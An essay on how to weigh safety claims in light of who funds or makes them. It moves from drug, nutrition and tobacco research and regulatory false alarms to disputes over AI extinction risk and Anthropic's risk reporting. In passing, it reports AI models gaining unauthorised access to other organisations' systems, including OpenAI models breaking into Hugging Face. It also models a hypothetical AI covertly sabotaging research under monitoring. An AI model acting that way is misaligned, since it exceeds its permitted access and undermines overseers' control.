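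An earlier review, *Pharmaceutical industry sponsorship and research outcome and quality* (2003), reports an odds ratio of 4.05. Much of the gap between that figure and 1.27 comes from the difference between odds and probabilities. If 70% of independent studies favour a product, the odds are 7 to 3. Multiplying those odds by 4.05 gives a probability of about 90%, which is only 1.29 times as high as 70%. News reports that present an odds ratio of four as "four times as likely" can greatly exaggerate the bias.

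The effect also appears in nutrition research. *Relationship between Funding Source and Conclusion among Nutrition-Related Scientific Articles* (Lesser, Ebbeling and colleagues, 2007) examined 206 articles on soft drinks, juice and milk. Two researchers classified the conclusions without knowing who had funded the work, and a third classified the funders without knowing the conclusions. Of the studies that tested a drink on people or human tissue, none of the 16 funded solely by industry reached an unfavourable conclusion, compared with seven of the other 19 (Katan, 2007, *Does Industry Sponsorship Undermine the Integrity of Nutrition Research?*).

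These numbers are small. Even if 17% of industry-funded studies reached unfavourable conclusions, there would be about a 5% chance of finding none in a sample of 16. Lesser and colleagues estimated that the odds of a favourable rather than an unfavourable conclusion were 7.6 times as high with industry funding, but the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 1.3 to 46. One company-funded study reached an unfavourable conclusion about a competitor's drink. The researchers counted it as favourable to the sponsor, which seems right, since a company can gain from a warning about a competitor's product.

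In 1998, Deborah Barnes and Lisa Bero analysed 106 review articles on the health effects of passive smoking and found a much larger gap. Of the 31 reviews by authors with ties to the tobacco industry, 29 concluded that passive smoking wasn't harmful. Only ten of the other 75 did. The gap remained after Barnes and Bero allowed for the quality of the reviews and whether they had been peer-reviewed.

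Passive smoking does cause disease, so the reviewers with tobacco ties were wrong 94% of the time and the others 13%. The drug and nutrition studies don't give error rates, because they compare sponsored research with other research, not with the truth. But Barnes and Bero had picked a subject on which the industry was wrong. Reviewers who always said "harmless" would have made no errors if the substance had been harmless.

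### How a sponsor gets a favourable result

Most of these results can be explained without fraud. Bero, also the senior author of the Cochrane review, and her colleagues list several ways a sponsor can affect a study, from how its question is framed to "spin" in its conclusions, according to Medical Xpress' *Industry funding biases drug trial studies in favor of sponsors' products* (2017).

A sponsor's influence can begin with the choice of question. A juice company might pay to find out whether its juice supplies vitamin C, and get an accurate answer, but not pay to find out whether the juice rots teeth. Lesser and colleagues suspect that companies fund only the studies they expect to help them. They found no study paid for entirely by industry in which the sponsor had nothing to gain.

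A drug company can also make its new drug look better by choosing a weak comparison, such as an effective rival drug at too low a dose. After the trial, it can leave a disappointing result unpublished. The 2003 review gives both practices as explanations for the funding effect, and reports that research paid for by drug companies was less likely to be published. A paper's wording can also be more favorable than its data. That is the most likely reason for Cochrane's finding that conclusions matched results less often in sponsored studies, and a reader can catch it by looking at the results first.

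People sometimes object that every scientist has some bias, such as a favourite theory or a political opinion. Lesser and colleagues reply that these biases tend to cancel out in the long run, because one researcher makes a career by defending a theory and another by demolishing it, while industry money always pushes in the same direction. This reply works where scientists disagree, but if nearly everyone in a field disliked soft drinks, their biases would add up just as industry money does.

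### Do companies simply test better products?

At least part of the funding effect has an innocent explanation. A company that spends $35 million on a late-stage trial will try to pick a drug that works, so its trials should succeed more often than other people's even if it runs and reports them perfectly.

How much a reader should discount a sponsored study depends heavily on whether this explanation is right. Suppose half of all new drugs work, and an independent trial favours a drug 80% of the time if it works and 30% of the time if it doesn't. A favourable result then has a likelihood ratio of about 2.7 (0.8/0.3) and raises the chance that the drug works from 50% to 73%. Overall, 55% of independent trials would be favourable, and Cochrane's ratio of 1.27 implies that about 70% of sponsored trials would be favourable.

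If bias accounts for the whole difference, sponsors must be turning about a third of their unfavourable results into favourable ones, through their choice of comparator, analysis or wording. A sponsored trial would then favour 87% of the drugs that work and 53% of those that don't:

$$\frac{0.80 + 0.33\times 0.20}{0.30 + 0.33\times 0.70} \approx \frac{0.87}{0.53} \approx 1.6$$

A favourable sponsored result would raise the chance that the drug works from 50% to only 62%. An unfavourable one would count against the drug by 3.5 to 1, the same as one from an independent trial, because the sponsor has no reason to bias a trial against its own drug.

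But the same ratio of 1.27 would arise if companies were only better at choosing drugs and about 80% of the drugs they tested worked. The reader should then put the chance that a company's drug works at 80%, and raise it to 91% after a favourable result. Cochrane's figure alone is compatible with either answer.

Oostrom (2024), in *Funding of Clinical Trials and Reported Drug Efficacy*, found a way to separate the two explanations by comparing trials that tested the same antidepressants or antipsychotics against the same rivals but were paid for by different companies or public bodies. Wyeth's antidepressant Effexor did better than Eli Lilly's Prozac in 12 of the 14 trials that Wyeth alone paid for, and in one of the three with other funding. A gap that large would arise by chance about one time in eight, so this example alone proves little, but Oostrom repeated the comparison across all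 the available trials of dozens of drugs.

Oostrom found that a drug's reported advantage over the others in a trial was on average 49% larger when its maker was a sponsor, and the drug was 73% more likely to rank first. Better products can't explain this, because she compared results for the same drugs. She also found that companies test better drugs, as the innocent explanation says, but choose weaker comparators. Both practices exaggerate the effect of sponsorship in the simpler comparisons that earlier reviewers made, but a substantial bias remained after she accounted for them.

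Most of that bias came from unpublished trials. When Oostrom included them, the sponsor's advantage shrank. She found no sign that sponsors had favoured their drugs through their choice of dose, trial length or patients, though they may have done so in ways her data didn't record. The advantage was also smaller after 2005, when leading medical journals began to refuse trials that researchers hadn't registered in advance.

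A doctor who ignored all sponsored research to avoid its bias would know very little about new drugs. Of 600 highly cited clinical trials published after 2018, 68% had industry funding, according to Scimex's *Industry funding common in recent influential clinical trials*.

### The search for false alarms

Hansen and Tickner set out to fill the gap that the European Environment Agency's first volume had left. They searched the literature and interviewed people from universities, industry, campaign groups and think tanks, and collected 88 cases that somebody had described as needless regulation. They counted a case as a false alarm only if regulators had acted against a suspected risk and later evidence gave at least "high confidence", meaning 67% or more, that the risk wasn't there. This is how they classed the 88:

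| Class | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The risk was real | 28 | Passive smoking and lung cancer |
| The evidence is still unsettled | 32 | Mobile phones |
| Regulators never acted | 11 | Coffee and pancreatic cancer |
| Critics looked at only part of the risk | 7 | Nuclear power |
| Reducing one risk would have raised another | 6 | Nitrites in bacon |
| False alarm | 4 | Saccharin |

The other three false alarms were about swine flu, food irradiation and a corn disease. American officials had farmers plant extra corn in 1971 because they expected a blight to destroy much of the harvest again, but it did far less damage than the year before. Regulators required a warning label on saccharin in 1977 because it caused bladder cancer in rats, but most scientists now think the mechanism doesn't operate in people. In 1968 regulators withdrew permission to irradiate canned bacon after animals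 fed irradiated food had fewer surviving young, and they approved no new irradiated foods until the 1980s.

A false alarm about swine flu led to deaths in 1976. In January of that year, a new strain of flu infected soldiers at Fort Dix, New Jersey, and one of them died. The strain resembled the one behind the 1918 pandemic, and President Gerald Ford asked Congress for $135 million to vaccinate the whole country. About 40 million people got the vaccine. The pandemic never came, but by mid-December doctors had reported 107 cases of Guillain-Barré syndrome, a rare nerve disease, including six deaths. The disease was several times as common among vaccinated people as among unvaccinated people.

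An alarm can be false and still have been worth acting on. The 1957 flu pandemic cost the United States about $7 billion, so a $135 million swine flu vaccination programme that could prevent a repeat was worth the money if the chance of one was above 2%. Few experts in early 1976 would have put it lower. But one adviser had suggested making the vaccine and storing it until the flu reappeared. The head of the Center for Disease Control thought distribution would then take too long. He may have been right, but storing the vaccine would have spared the people it harmed, and the official record of the advisers' meeting shows no real discussion of the idea. Two studies, one of British volunteers and one of monkeys, also suggested the virus was mild, and the programme's scientists knew of the British results.

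Hansen and Tickner conclude that false alarms are "few and far between" and that fear of them shouldn't stop governments from taking precautions. The original version of the study, Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner (2007), in *Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health*, reached much the same conclusion. Cox (2007), in *Regulatory False Positives*, objected that the researchers called many risks "real" without evidence that they had harmed anyone or could do so. Cox argued that they had sometimes treated a regulator's deliberately cautious assumption as a measurement, or a statistical association as proof of a cause. The objection has some force, since the list of real risks includes the flavouring monosodium glutamate, which the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regards as generally safe.

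The Scientific Alliance, a British group critical of the precautionary principle, complained in an article for Cambridge Network that the level of confidence in each case was the researchers' own judgement. It also pointed out that, under their definition, a scare counts as a false alarm only if a regulator acted on it. That rule makes sense for studying regulation, but it leaves out many false warnings. For example, parents who refuse a vaccine because of a baseless scare may harm their children even if no regulator acts on it.

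The definition has another weakness. A product that stays on sale keeps producing evidence about its safety, while one that regulators ban early may produce hardly any. If the ban was a mistake, nobody may ever gather the evidence to prove it, and the case will stay classed as unsettled indefinitely. The benefits that people missed because of the ban are just as hard to see.

Four of the 88 cases, or 5%, are accepted as false alarms. The figure would be 53% if all the unsettled cases and all those in which regulators never acted were also false. Critics of regulation picked these cases because they looked like false alarms, so the list would rarely include alarms that everyone now accepts as true. Neither percentage is therefore the error rate of people who give warnings.

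The 88 cases are better evidence about the critics. Hansen and Tickner judged that the dismissed danger was real in 28 of them, or about a third, including acid rain and the destruction of the ozone layer. Even if Cox's objections ruled out half of the 28, people confident enough to publish a list of false alarms would have been wrong about roughly one case in six.

The sociologist Allan Mazur used a fairer list of 31 public controversies from 1948 to 1971, collected by an earlier researcher, Edward Lawless. Resources' *True Warnings and False Alarms* describes how Mazur checked a generation later which fears had been justified. He found that warnings were true more than twice as often when they reached the press from scientists working in a conventional way at orthodox institutions as when they came from government officials or citizen campaigners. With only 31 cases this is a rough guide,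 but it relies on the source of the warning, which a newspaper reader could have known at the time.

### When the makers were mostly right

In the early 1990s, many American women with silicone breast implants believed that leaking silicone had given them diseases of the immune system, such as lupus. In 1992 the FDA restricted the implants mainly to women having reconstructive surgery, because the makers hadn't supplied enough evidence that they were safe. Dow Corning, the best-known maker, insisted that its implants didn't cause these diseases, but it filed for bankruptcy in 1995 because of lawsuits.

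Outside researchers largely came to agree. In 1994 a team at the Mayo Clinic compared 749 women who had implants with 1,498 similar women who didn't, and found no significant difference in rates of such diseases. The study was too small to rule out even a doubling of the risk, but larger ones followed. In 1999 a committee of the Institute of Medicine, which advises the US government, found no convincing evidence that implants caused disease throughout the body. It did find that ruptures and painful scarring near the implant were common. The FDA allowed silicone implants back on general sale in 2006. A 2018 analysis of nearly 100,000 women reported higher rates of several immune diseases, though the FDA warned against drawing firm conclusions from it. Hansen and Tickner still class the matter as unsettled.

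Dow Corning's reassurance about its breast implants turned out to be mostly true, but it was weak evidence in 1992. Internal papers showed that some staff had worried about leaking gel and limited testing, and the company would probably have defended the implants whether or not they were safe. A listener who gave its word little weight and waited for the independent studies would have reached the right answer, while one who treated its interest as proof of guilt would have been wrong. Lawyers representing the women also had a financial interest, since they took a share of what the women won.

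In 2011 the FDA reported a different danger, a possible link between breast implants and a rare lymphoma, a cancer of the immune system that grows in the scar tissue around the implant. By July 2019 it knew of 573 cases worldwide, including 33 deaths. Most cases involved implants with a textured surface, and the FDA asked the manufacturer Allergan to recall the type responsible for most of them. Women with saline implants developed the cancer too, so the silicone filling wasn't the cause.

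Nobody in the 1990s dispute was arguing about this cancer, and the early studies were unlikely to find it. If it struck one woman in 10,000, a study of 749 women would have had about a 7% chance of including even one case. Researchers could test and largely confirm the claim that implants don't cause lupus, but the broader claim that implants are safe also covered dangers nobody had yet thought to look for.

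### When the person raising the alarm had the payment

In February 1998 Andrew Wakefield, a doctor at the Royal Free Hospital in London, and his colleagues published a paper in *The Lancet* about 12 children with bowel problems and developmental disorders, mostly autism. The parents or doctors of several children remembered the first signs appearing soon after the combined measles, mumps and rubella (MMR) vaccine. Wakefield and his colleagues wrote that they hadn't proved a link, but he told a press conference that children should have the three vaccines separately.

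Even without any dishonesty, the paper would have been very weak evidence. Children have their first MMR injection at about the age when parents start to notice autism. Suppose 500,000 children a year have the injection, one in 200 of them is autistic, and their parents first notice signs at a random point in the following year. The parents of about 100 children a year would then first notice signs within two weeks of the injection by coincidence, so anyone looking for 12 such children could find them.

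A lawyer preparing a case against the vaccine's manufacturers had hired Wakefield two years before the paper appeared, and Wakefield eventually received more than £400,000 from public legal aid funds for this work. Some of the 12 children had come to the hospital through the lawyer or campaigners against the vaccine, although the paper described them as a consecutive series of ordinary referrals. Readers of *The Lancet* knew none of this until the journalist Brian Deer began to expose it in 2004. Ten of the paper's authors withdrew its interpretation that year, and the journal retracted the paper in 2010.

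The MMR vaccine's manufacturers gained from reassurance, and the reassurance was correct. A reader who discounted only what companies said would have trusted the wrong side. People who relied on Mazur's clue would also have gone wrong, at least at first, because the warning came from a doctor at a respected teaching hospital and appeared in a leading journal. Much better data settled the question. In 2002 Danish researchers reported on 537,000 children and found that autism was no more common among those who had received MMR.

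Hansen and Tickner class the MMR scare as an alarm that regulators never acted on, so it isn't one of their four false alarms. (The Scientific Alliance wrongly reported that Hansen and Tickner thought the question was still open.) But parents did act on the scare, and in England the proportion of children who had the vaccine by age two fell from about 92% in the mid-1990s to 80% in 2003–04. Measles later began to spread again.

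### What carries over to a new technology

These studies don't provide a single error rate that can be applied to a new technology. Companies' reassurance is probably true for the great majority of products, since most products are harmless and harmless products rarely get studied. It has been wrong much more often about products that reputable scientists had already warned about, though nobody has measured how often on a fair sample. Someone judging a disputed technology should therefore compare it with other disputed products rather than with all products.

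The direction of the funding effect is more likely to hold for AI research than its size. Researchers have found the effect in studies of drugs, soft drinks and tobacco, so it would be surprising if it were absent from AI research funded by AI companies. Its size varies with the rules and the money at stake. Oostrom found a larger effect for more novel drugs and for drugs with bigger markets, which suggests the effect could be larger still for a new and very profitable technology with no register of unpublished tests.

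Even a rough discount can be useful. Suppose a town thinks there is a 10% chance that a product is dangerous, and will accept it only if the chance falls below 1%. If safety studies had the same likelihood ratios as the drug trials above, one favourable study would lower that estimate to about 4% if it was independent and 6% if the maker had paid for it. To get below 1%, the town would need three favourable independent studies, or five paid for by the maker. Five would be enough only if the studies' errors were unrelated, which is unlikely when the same company chose the questions for all of them.

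## Who reassures and who warns about AI, and what each stands to gain

On September 8, 2026, the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, which makes the Claude AI models, and left the AI industry. He wrote that Anthropic and his former employer, OpenAI, were "gambling with our lives". The next day Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's work on alignment (getting AI systems to do what people intend), said that Coxon was right. Hubinger put the chance of AI killing everyone within the decade above 10%. State of AI's *Anthropic Spent Five Years Warning That AI Could Kill Us* (2026) notes that most headlines left out his caveat that he thinks the risk from current models is low and worries about future ones that can improve themselves.

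That weekend Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for the industry to slow down. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, lists the three parts of Amodei's plan. Every leading AI company would let outside evaluators work inside it, AI labs in democratic countries would commit to common rules, and the United States would coordinate with China. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk both responded favourably.

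President Donald Trump posted that the idea of AI "destroying Humanity" was a "HOAX", and phoned Huang while Huang was on stage at a conference to say much the same. Huang didn't use the word himself, but he called Amodei's and Altman's warnings "irresponsible" in the television interview where he put the chance of the world ending by 2030 at zero. He said the warnings made no sense to him, "so they must be doing it for ulterior reasons".

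### Huang's reasons

Huang's main objection is that the predictions have no scientific basis. Geoffrey Hinton, who helped invent the methods behind modern AI, estimates a 10% to 20% chance that AI causes societal collapse. Asked about this estimate in an interview reported in *Enough predictions* (Scribner, 2026), Huang said, "Just because it comes from a scientist doesn't make it scientific." He also called the alarmists' track record "horrible" and said that fear itself does harm, for instance by putting young people off college.

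Huang also thinks governments should regulate actual harm, not "hypothetical, theoretical harm". He compares AI to cars, which became safer as the technology advanced. In his view, safety is mainly an engineering problem, and existing law can deal with companies that hurt people. He says the companies calling for a slowdown really want to be "relieved of the laws we do have", apparently meaning the antitrust rules that stop competitors from agreeing to slow down.

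Huang has called safety "paramount" and wants the industry to go "as fast as we can, but not faster than we should". He also said that a company should pause or pace its work if it felt out of control. Dina (2026), in *Huang said pace yourselves in August. Now he says 0%*, interprets the later interview as a hardening of his position. His advice on speed may have hardened, but he had already called the idea of extinction "complete nonsense" in July, so his view on that hardly changed.

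### What each speaker has at stake

Most of Huang's wealth is in Nvidia shares, so he gains from the fast AI growth that sells its chips. His support for safety engineering also suits the company. On September 28 Nvidia launched a system for keeping AI agents within their permitted limits, and said the system could have stopped OpenAI's models from breaking into Hugging Face. Nvidia therefore gains when people think AI needs better controls, but loses when they think AI needs to slow down. Huang's public views closely match these interests, though he may hold them for other reasons.

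Trump gave no argument in his post, so readers have only his word. He has promised not to "stifle growth", and he benefits politically while the AI boom lasts. He leaves office in January 2029, so a later president would face many of the harms.

Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and Yoshua Bengio for work on deep learning, puts the risk below 0.01%, according to *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025). He has long argued that today's language models won't lead to human-level intelligence, and that engineers can build safe goals into machines that reach it. He runs an AI company worth about $3 billion. Marc Andreessen, whose firm invests in AI start-ups, argued in a 2023 essay that AI won't decide to kill anyone because it isn't alive and wants nothing. He added that some companies hope to profit from new rules, and that people who work in AI safety are paid to be alarmed.

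Andreessen's last point has some merit. A safety group that concluded AI was harmless would lose its donors and its purpose. The downside of a mistaken warning is the good that society gives up by heeding it, and a charity would bear very little of that loss.

| Speaker | Claim | What belief in it would bring the speaker | What the speaker loses if it is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huang | No chance of the world ending by 2030 | More chip sales and a higher share price | His life if everyone dies, and part of a vast fortune in a smaller disaster |
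| Trump | The fears are a hoax | A longer boom and credit for it | His life if everyone dies, but little from harms that appear after 2029 |
| LeCun | A risk below 0.01% | Fewer limits on his company | His life if everyone dies, and his scientific reputation |
| Amodei | A 10% to 25% chance of catastrophe | A name for care, and rules Anthropic already follows, but also lawsuits | Sales lost to delay, and his reputation |
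| Safety groups | A serious danger | Donations, influence and jobs | Their reputation, and a small share of the lost benefits |

Amodei's figure in the table is for the chance that something goes "really quite catastrophically wrong on the scale of human civilization", as *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) quotes him. News reports often present it as the chance that AI destroys humanity, which is a narrower and worse outcome.

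### The corporate plot theory

Many people share Huang's suspicion that AI companies warn about AI for their own benefit. The blogger Scott Alexander collected the main versions in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (2026). In one, the warnings are advertising, since software capable of killing everyone must also be capable of office work such as accounting. In another, talk of extinction distracts the public from present harms such as plagiarism. In the most popular version, the companies want regulatory capture, where an industry gains control of the officials who are supposed to restrain it. If the government believes that only a few large companies can be trusted with a dangerous product, it may shut out the rest.

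Critics on the left and the right have made this last charge. Noah (2026), in *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way*, thinks Trump is foolish to reject regulation but doesn't want Anthropic and OpenAI to design it. The Alpena News' *Against AI regulatory capture* (2026) cites the Civil Aeronautics Board, which regulated American airlines for 40 years without approving a single new trunk carrier. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the AI companies' request for an antitrust exemption a ruse. These critics don't sell chips, so their agreement with Huang gives the charge some support that doesn't depend on his word.

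Alexander considers all versions of the theory clearly false because experts without ties to the companies are just as worried, the companies' leaders were worried before they had companies, and the plot would be very stupid. He has a stake in the argument because he co-wrote the *AI 2027* scenario, which warned that AI could soon kill everyone. But readers can check his first two reasons without trusting him.

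### Are unaffiliated experts just as worried?

Alexander relies mainly on a 2024 survey of 1,580 researchers, most of them academics, who had presented papers at major AI conferences. Over half gave at least a 10% chance that AI would wipe out humanity or leave it permanently and severely disempowered, and 72% wanted safety research to have higher priority.

AI Impacts, which ran the survey, has published much more about how it ran the previous one. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, reports the answers 2,778 researchers gave in October 2023. AI Impacts had written to everyone it could reach who had published in any of six leading journals and conferences, about 20,000 people, and 15% replied.

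A low response rate could skew the results if worried people were more likely to reply. If every researcher who ignored the invitation would have answered "zero", the true median would be zero too. AI Impacts' *FAQ* gives good reasons to doubt that the bias was so extreme. The invitation mentioned only "the future of AI progress", and about 95% of those who started the survey finished it, so few people left when they saw the questions about extinction. Only about 10% said they had a particular interest in the social impact of very advanced AI. Those who had thought about that impact little or very little gave a median risk of 5%, the same as the whole group.

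*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports answers to almost the same question from people who had chosen to attend a Harvard event on the subject. Their median answer was in the 40% to 60% range.

The checks show that activists didn't produce the 5% figure, but also make the figure look less like expert knowledge. If people who have barely thought about a question give the same answer as everyone else, the answer probably doesn't come from careful study. Building AI systems is also different from forecasting their effects on civilisation. AI Impacts itself calls the figures rough estimates.

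The wording of the questions affected the answers too. When AI Impacts asked about extinction or severe disempowerment from any advance in AI, the median was 5% and the mean 16.2%, because a minority gave very high figures. When it asked other researchers only about such outcomes caused by humans losing control of AI, the median was 10%. If both groups held the same views, the second median should be no higher than the first, since losing control is only one way AI could cause such outcomes. On a third question, 38% gave at least a 10% chance of "extremely bad" outcomes from AI that outperforms people at every task. Alexander's "over half" therefore depends partly on which question he chose. Disempowerment also covers futures in which people survive but no longer control what happens to them.

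The plot theory still fails, because it requires researchers outside the companies to be much less worried than those inside. In 2023, researchers in universities and in industry both gave medians of at least 5%. In a more recent survey, more than half of the AI researchers questioned favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced systems (Sandle, 2026, *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*).

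Alexander's individual examples are weaker. He points out that two of the three Turing Award winners are alarmed and that neither was affiliated with a major AI company, but Hinton worked at Google until 2023, when he resigned to speak about the danger. Hinton's estimate of the risk also varies by source. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) gives 50%, Alexander gives 10% to 50%, and *The AI Risk Spectrum* gives 10% to 20%. Hinton told CNN that such figures are a "wild guess".

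### Did the leaders worry before they had companies?

The evidence for Alexander's second reason is better. In October 2013, when Amodei didn't work in technology, he took part in a long recorded discussion with Eliezer Yudkowsky and others about how to deal with the danger from superintelligence. In a 2017 interview, when he worked at OpenAI, he said he feared an arms race in which companies would neglect safety, and hoped they could be made to cooperate. Altman wrote in 2015, months before he helped found OpenAI, that an AI might wipe people out while pursuing some unrelated goal.

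Some people warned about AI before they had an AI company to promote, so a company's interests can't explain how they came to hold that view. The same defence works for Yann LeCun, who dismissed the danger for years before he started his company, though he spent most of that time at Facebook, now Meta. Consistency over time shows that a belief came before a particular interest, but people on both sides can show that consistency.

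A person can also be sincerely afraid and still choose remedies that suit his business. Karpf thinks Amodei believes what he says, but observes that Amodei was "not worried enough to delay going public". Karpf also argues that each part of the plan would help Anthropic, which already does much of the testing it wants the government to require of everyone. Amodei wanted AI companies to cooperate before Anthropic existed, so his interest in the company didn't create that idea, but it may have shaped details such as who would pay the outside evaluators and whether a company could dismiss them.

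### Would the plot be foolish?

A company that says its product might kill everyone invites lawsuits and hostile laws, and may frighten its customers. Companies usually spend money to keep such statements quiet. Bankers had discussed listing Anthropic at a valuation of up to $2 trillion, and State of AI argues that no bank preparing such a listing would want a company employee to announce, weeks beforehand, that the company had no plan for controlling superintelligence.

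Alexander's reply makes a deliberate plot unlikely, but companies may still benefit from a fear they honestly feel. Anthropic's reputation for taking the danger seriously helps it recruit, and was why Coxon joined. Fisher misjudged the evidence on smoking without conspiring with the tobacco companies, and AI executives could similarly overestimate, without any conspiracy, how much the world needs them in particular to build AI safely. A listener can therefore still suspect that the companies' preferred solutions favor the companies too much.

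In Huang's version of the theory, the warnings made no sense, so the people giving them must have hidden motives, though he said he didn't know what those motives were. Because he inferred the motives from his belief that the warnings were absurd, he can't also use them as evidence that the warnings are false.

### Warnings that cost money

When Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024, he refused to sign an agreement not to criticise the company, although he expected this could cost him about $2 million in shares. OpenAI said it wouldn't take such shares from former employees, but only after he had refused. Coxon probably gave up millions of dollars by leaving Anthropic before it sold shares to the public. It is hard to see why either would do this without believing in the danger. Kokotajlo now runs a group that publishes forecasts of dangerous AI, which gives him an interest in being right,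 but he acquired that interest after refusing to sign.

Hubinger gave up less by warning, because he kept his job. Still, he raised alarm before a share sale, when a company usually wants calm, and he made the damaging admission that Anthropic has no plan yet for aligning superintelligence. He knows this first-hand, so the admission is a better reason to listen to him than his 10% estimate, which is a guess about the whole world.

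Alexander says dozens of others have left AI companies to warn about the danger. Those departures are selected evidence, because OpenAI and Anthropic employ thousands of people, and an employee who thinks the danger is exaggerated has no reason to resign over it or tell the newspapers. The departures show that some well-informed people are very worried, but not what a typical employee thinks. If a researcher gave up a well-paid post at a safety group to say that the danger was overblown, listeners should take her reassurance as seriously as Coxon's warning.

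### What Anthropic told its investors

On October 26, 2026, Anthropic published its prospectus, the document a company must file before it first sells shares to the American public. It warned potential investors that AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" and acknowledged that people inside the company share this concern. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) also quotes the prospectus's warning that the losses from a catastrophe might be more than any "single insurer, and potentially the insurance industry in the aggregate", could cover.

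Investors can sue over a prospectus that contains a false statement or leaves out something important, which makes it a more serious document than an essay or an interview. But a company that leaves out a risk may be sued if the risk comes true, while one that lists a risk that never materialises is hardly ever penalised. Lawyers therefore include every risk they can think of. About 69,800 of the 240,000 words in Anthropic's prospectus describe risks. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, compares this with 15,600 words in Meta's prospectus and knows of no other modern company that has gone to such extremes.

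Ordinary over-warning doesn't fully explain the extinction passage, because most companies don't mention human extinction. But Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had already publicly put the risk at 10% to 25%, so the company's lawyers would have found it hard to leave the warning out. If the company would include it with probability 0.99 when its managers believed it, and 0.9 when they privately thought it was nonsense, the likelihood ratio is 1.1, and the prospectus adds almost no evidence beyond Amodei's earlier statement.

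The legal penalty has more effect on statements of fact than on statements about what "could" happen. Anthropic disclosed that four of its models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during security tests. If that were false, or if there had been ten such models, investors would have grounds to sue. Nobody can sue because a possible catastrophe failed to occur. Anthropic also warns in the prospectus that its public statements about AI risk "may be used against us in litigation". This is a lawyer's caution, but giving warnings does carry a real legal risk, which counts against the idea that they are free advertising.

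The liability also extends only to investors. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, points out that the prospectus covers harm to other people only where it might become a cost to the company. He proposes a separate statement of risks to the public, and maintains a list of 103 AI harms and risks that could inform it, including false accusations by a Dutch fraud-detection algorithm. People harmed in such ways get no disclosure whose signers could be sued over it.

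### What is Huang's zero worth?

Suppose a listener thinks there is a 30% chance that AI poses a serious danger before the end of 2030, meaning a 3% risk of catastrophe, and a 70% chance that it poses practically none. The overall risk is 0.9%. If Huang would be 90% likely to say "zero" if there were no serious danger and 80% likely to say it if there were, his statement lowers the listener's estimate from 0.9% to about 0.83%. The estimate would fall to about 0.4% if the same statement came from a well-informed expert with nothing to gain, who would be just as likely as Huang to say it if there were no serious danger but only 30% likely if there were. These figures are invented, but they show that Huang's interest removes most of the reassurance his statement could have given, though it doesn't push the estimate above 0.9%.

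His arguments have to be judged on their merits. He is right that nobody has a scientific method for arriving at 10%, and Hinton agrees with him, but nobody has one for arriving at zero either. If there is too little evidence to calculate the risk, it can't be ruled out.

The track record he complains about is mixed. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) follows 11 prominent predictions about AI, and only one of the five settled by September had come true. Hinton had predicted that AI would make radiologists obsolete, and Amodei that it would write 90% of code by 2025. But most of the failed predictions were too early. By mid-2026, Amodei reported in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that AI wrote most of the code at the major AI companies. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) report in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that Kokotajlo's group first put progress at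 about 65% of the pace it had predicted in *AI 2027*, then revised the figure to about 75%.

The sceptics do less well in a wider comparison. Todd (2026), in *AI wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored forecasts against 18 months of progress and found that the public, AI experts and expert forecasters had all expected AI to advance more slowly than it did. Company leaders had expected slightly faster progress than occurred. The result supports Todd's own argument in 2025 that very advanced AI might arrive by 2030, but he also scored his own forecasts as too slow.

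These scores concern how fast AI improves, not whether it will cause a disaster. Few predictions of disaster can be checked yet. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, complain that there is no standard argument to answer. They founded an AI company, so they have an interest like Huang's, but their complaint has some merit. Even Coxon's warning that AI could be out of control by the end of 2027 is hard to refute, because saying that something could happen isn't proved wrong when it doesn't.

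The comparison with cars works for harms that society can survive and learn from. Early cars killed people a few at a time, and engineers and lawmakers learned from the crashes how to make later cars safer. The same process may well fix AI agents that break into other companies' computers, but it can't fix extinction, which is the harm Huang was ruling out. His point that fear is itself harmful is a reason to warn carefully, but it doesn't affect how large the danger is.

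Huang's claim also covers only the period to 2030. If AI had a 10% chance of destroying humanity over the next hundred years, spread evenly, the chance by the end of 2030 would be only about 0.4%. So Huang could be almost right about 2030 even if most of the danger researchers fear came later. His claim matters more as a reply to someone like Hubinger, who expects much of the danger within a decade, but Huang would need to explain why that danger is impossible and not just unproven. He could start by saying what an AI system would have to do for him to raise his estimate above zero.

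## What AI developers say about their own systems, and who checks it

Huang was talking about AI as a whole, which nobody can test. A company that calls its own model safe enough is making a narrower claim, and someone with the right access can check much of it. On August 14, 2026, Anthropic published a 186-page report on the risks from its models as of July 15. Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as "low", up from "very low" in February, and gave recent cybersecurity incidents as a reason for the change, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026).

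### What a safety claim contains

The misalignment section of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) rests on eight claims. One is that the models probably can't do much harm covertly. Others concern misbehaviour Anthropic knows about, misbehaviour it may have missed, and safeguards that could stop either from ending in catastrophe. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz went through the argument claim by claim. As Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, explains, Anthropic divides the total risk among several kinds of misalignment and breaks each one into three factors:

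$$\text{risk} = \sum_i p_i \, h_i \, u_i$$

Here $p_i$ is the probability that a given kind of misalignment occurs, $h_i$ is the expected harm if it does, and $u_i$ is the fraction of that harm that safeguards fail to prevent. Suppose there is a 5% chance that a model secretly sabotages research, the sabotage would do $10 billion of damage, and monitoring would prevent 90% of it. The expected loss is $50 million. If monitoring would prevent only half, the expected loss is $250 million.

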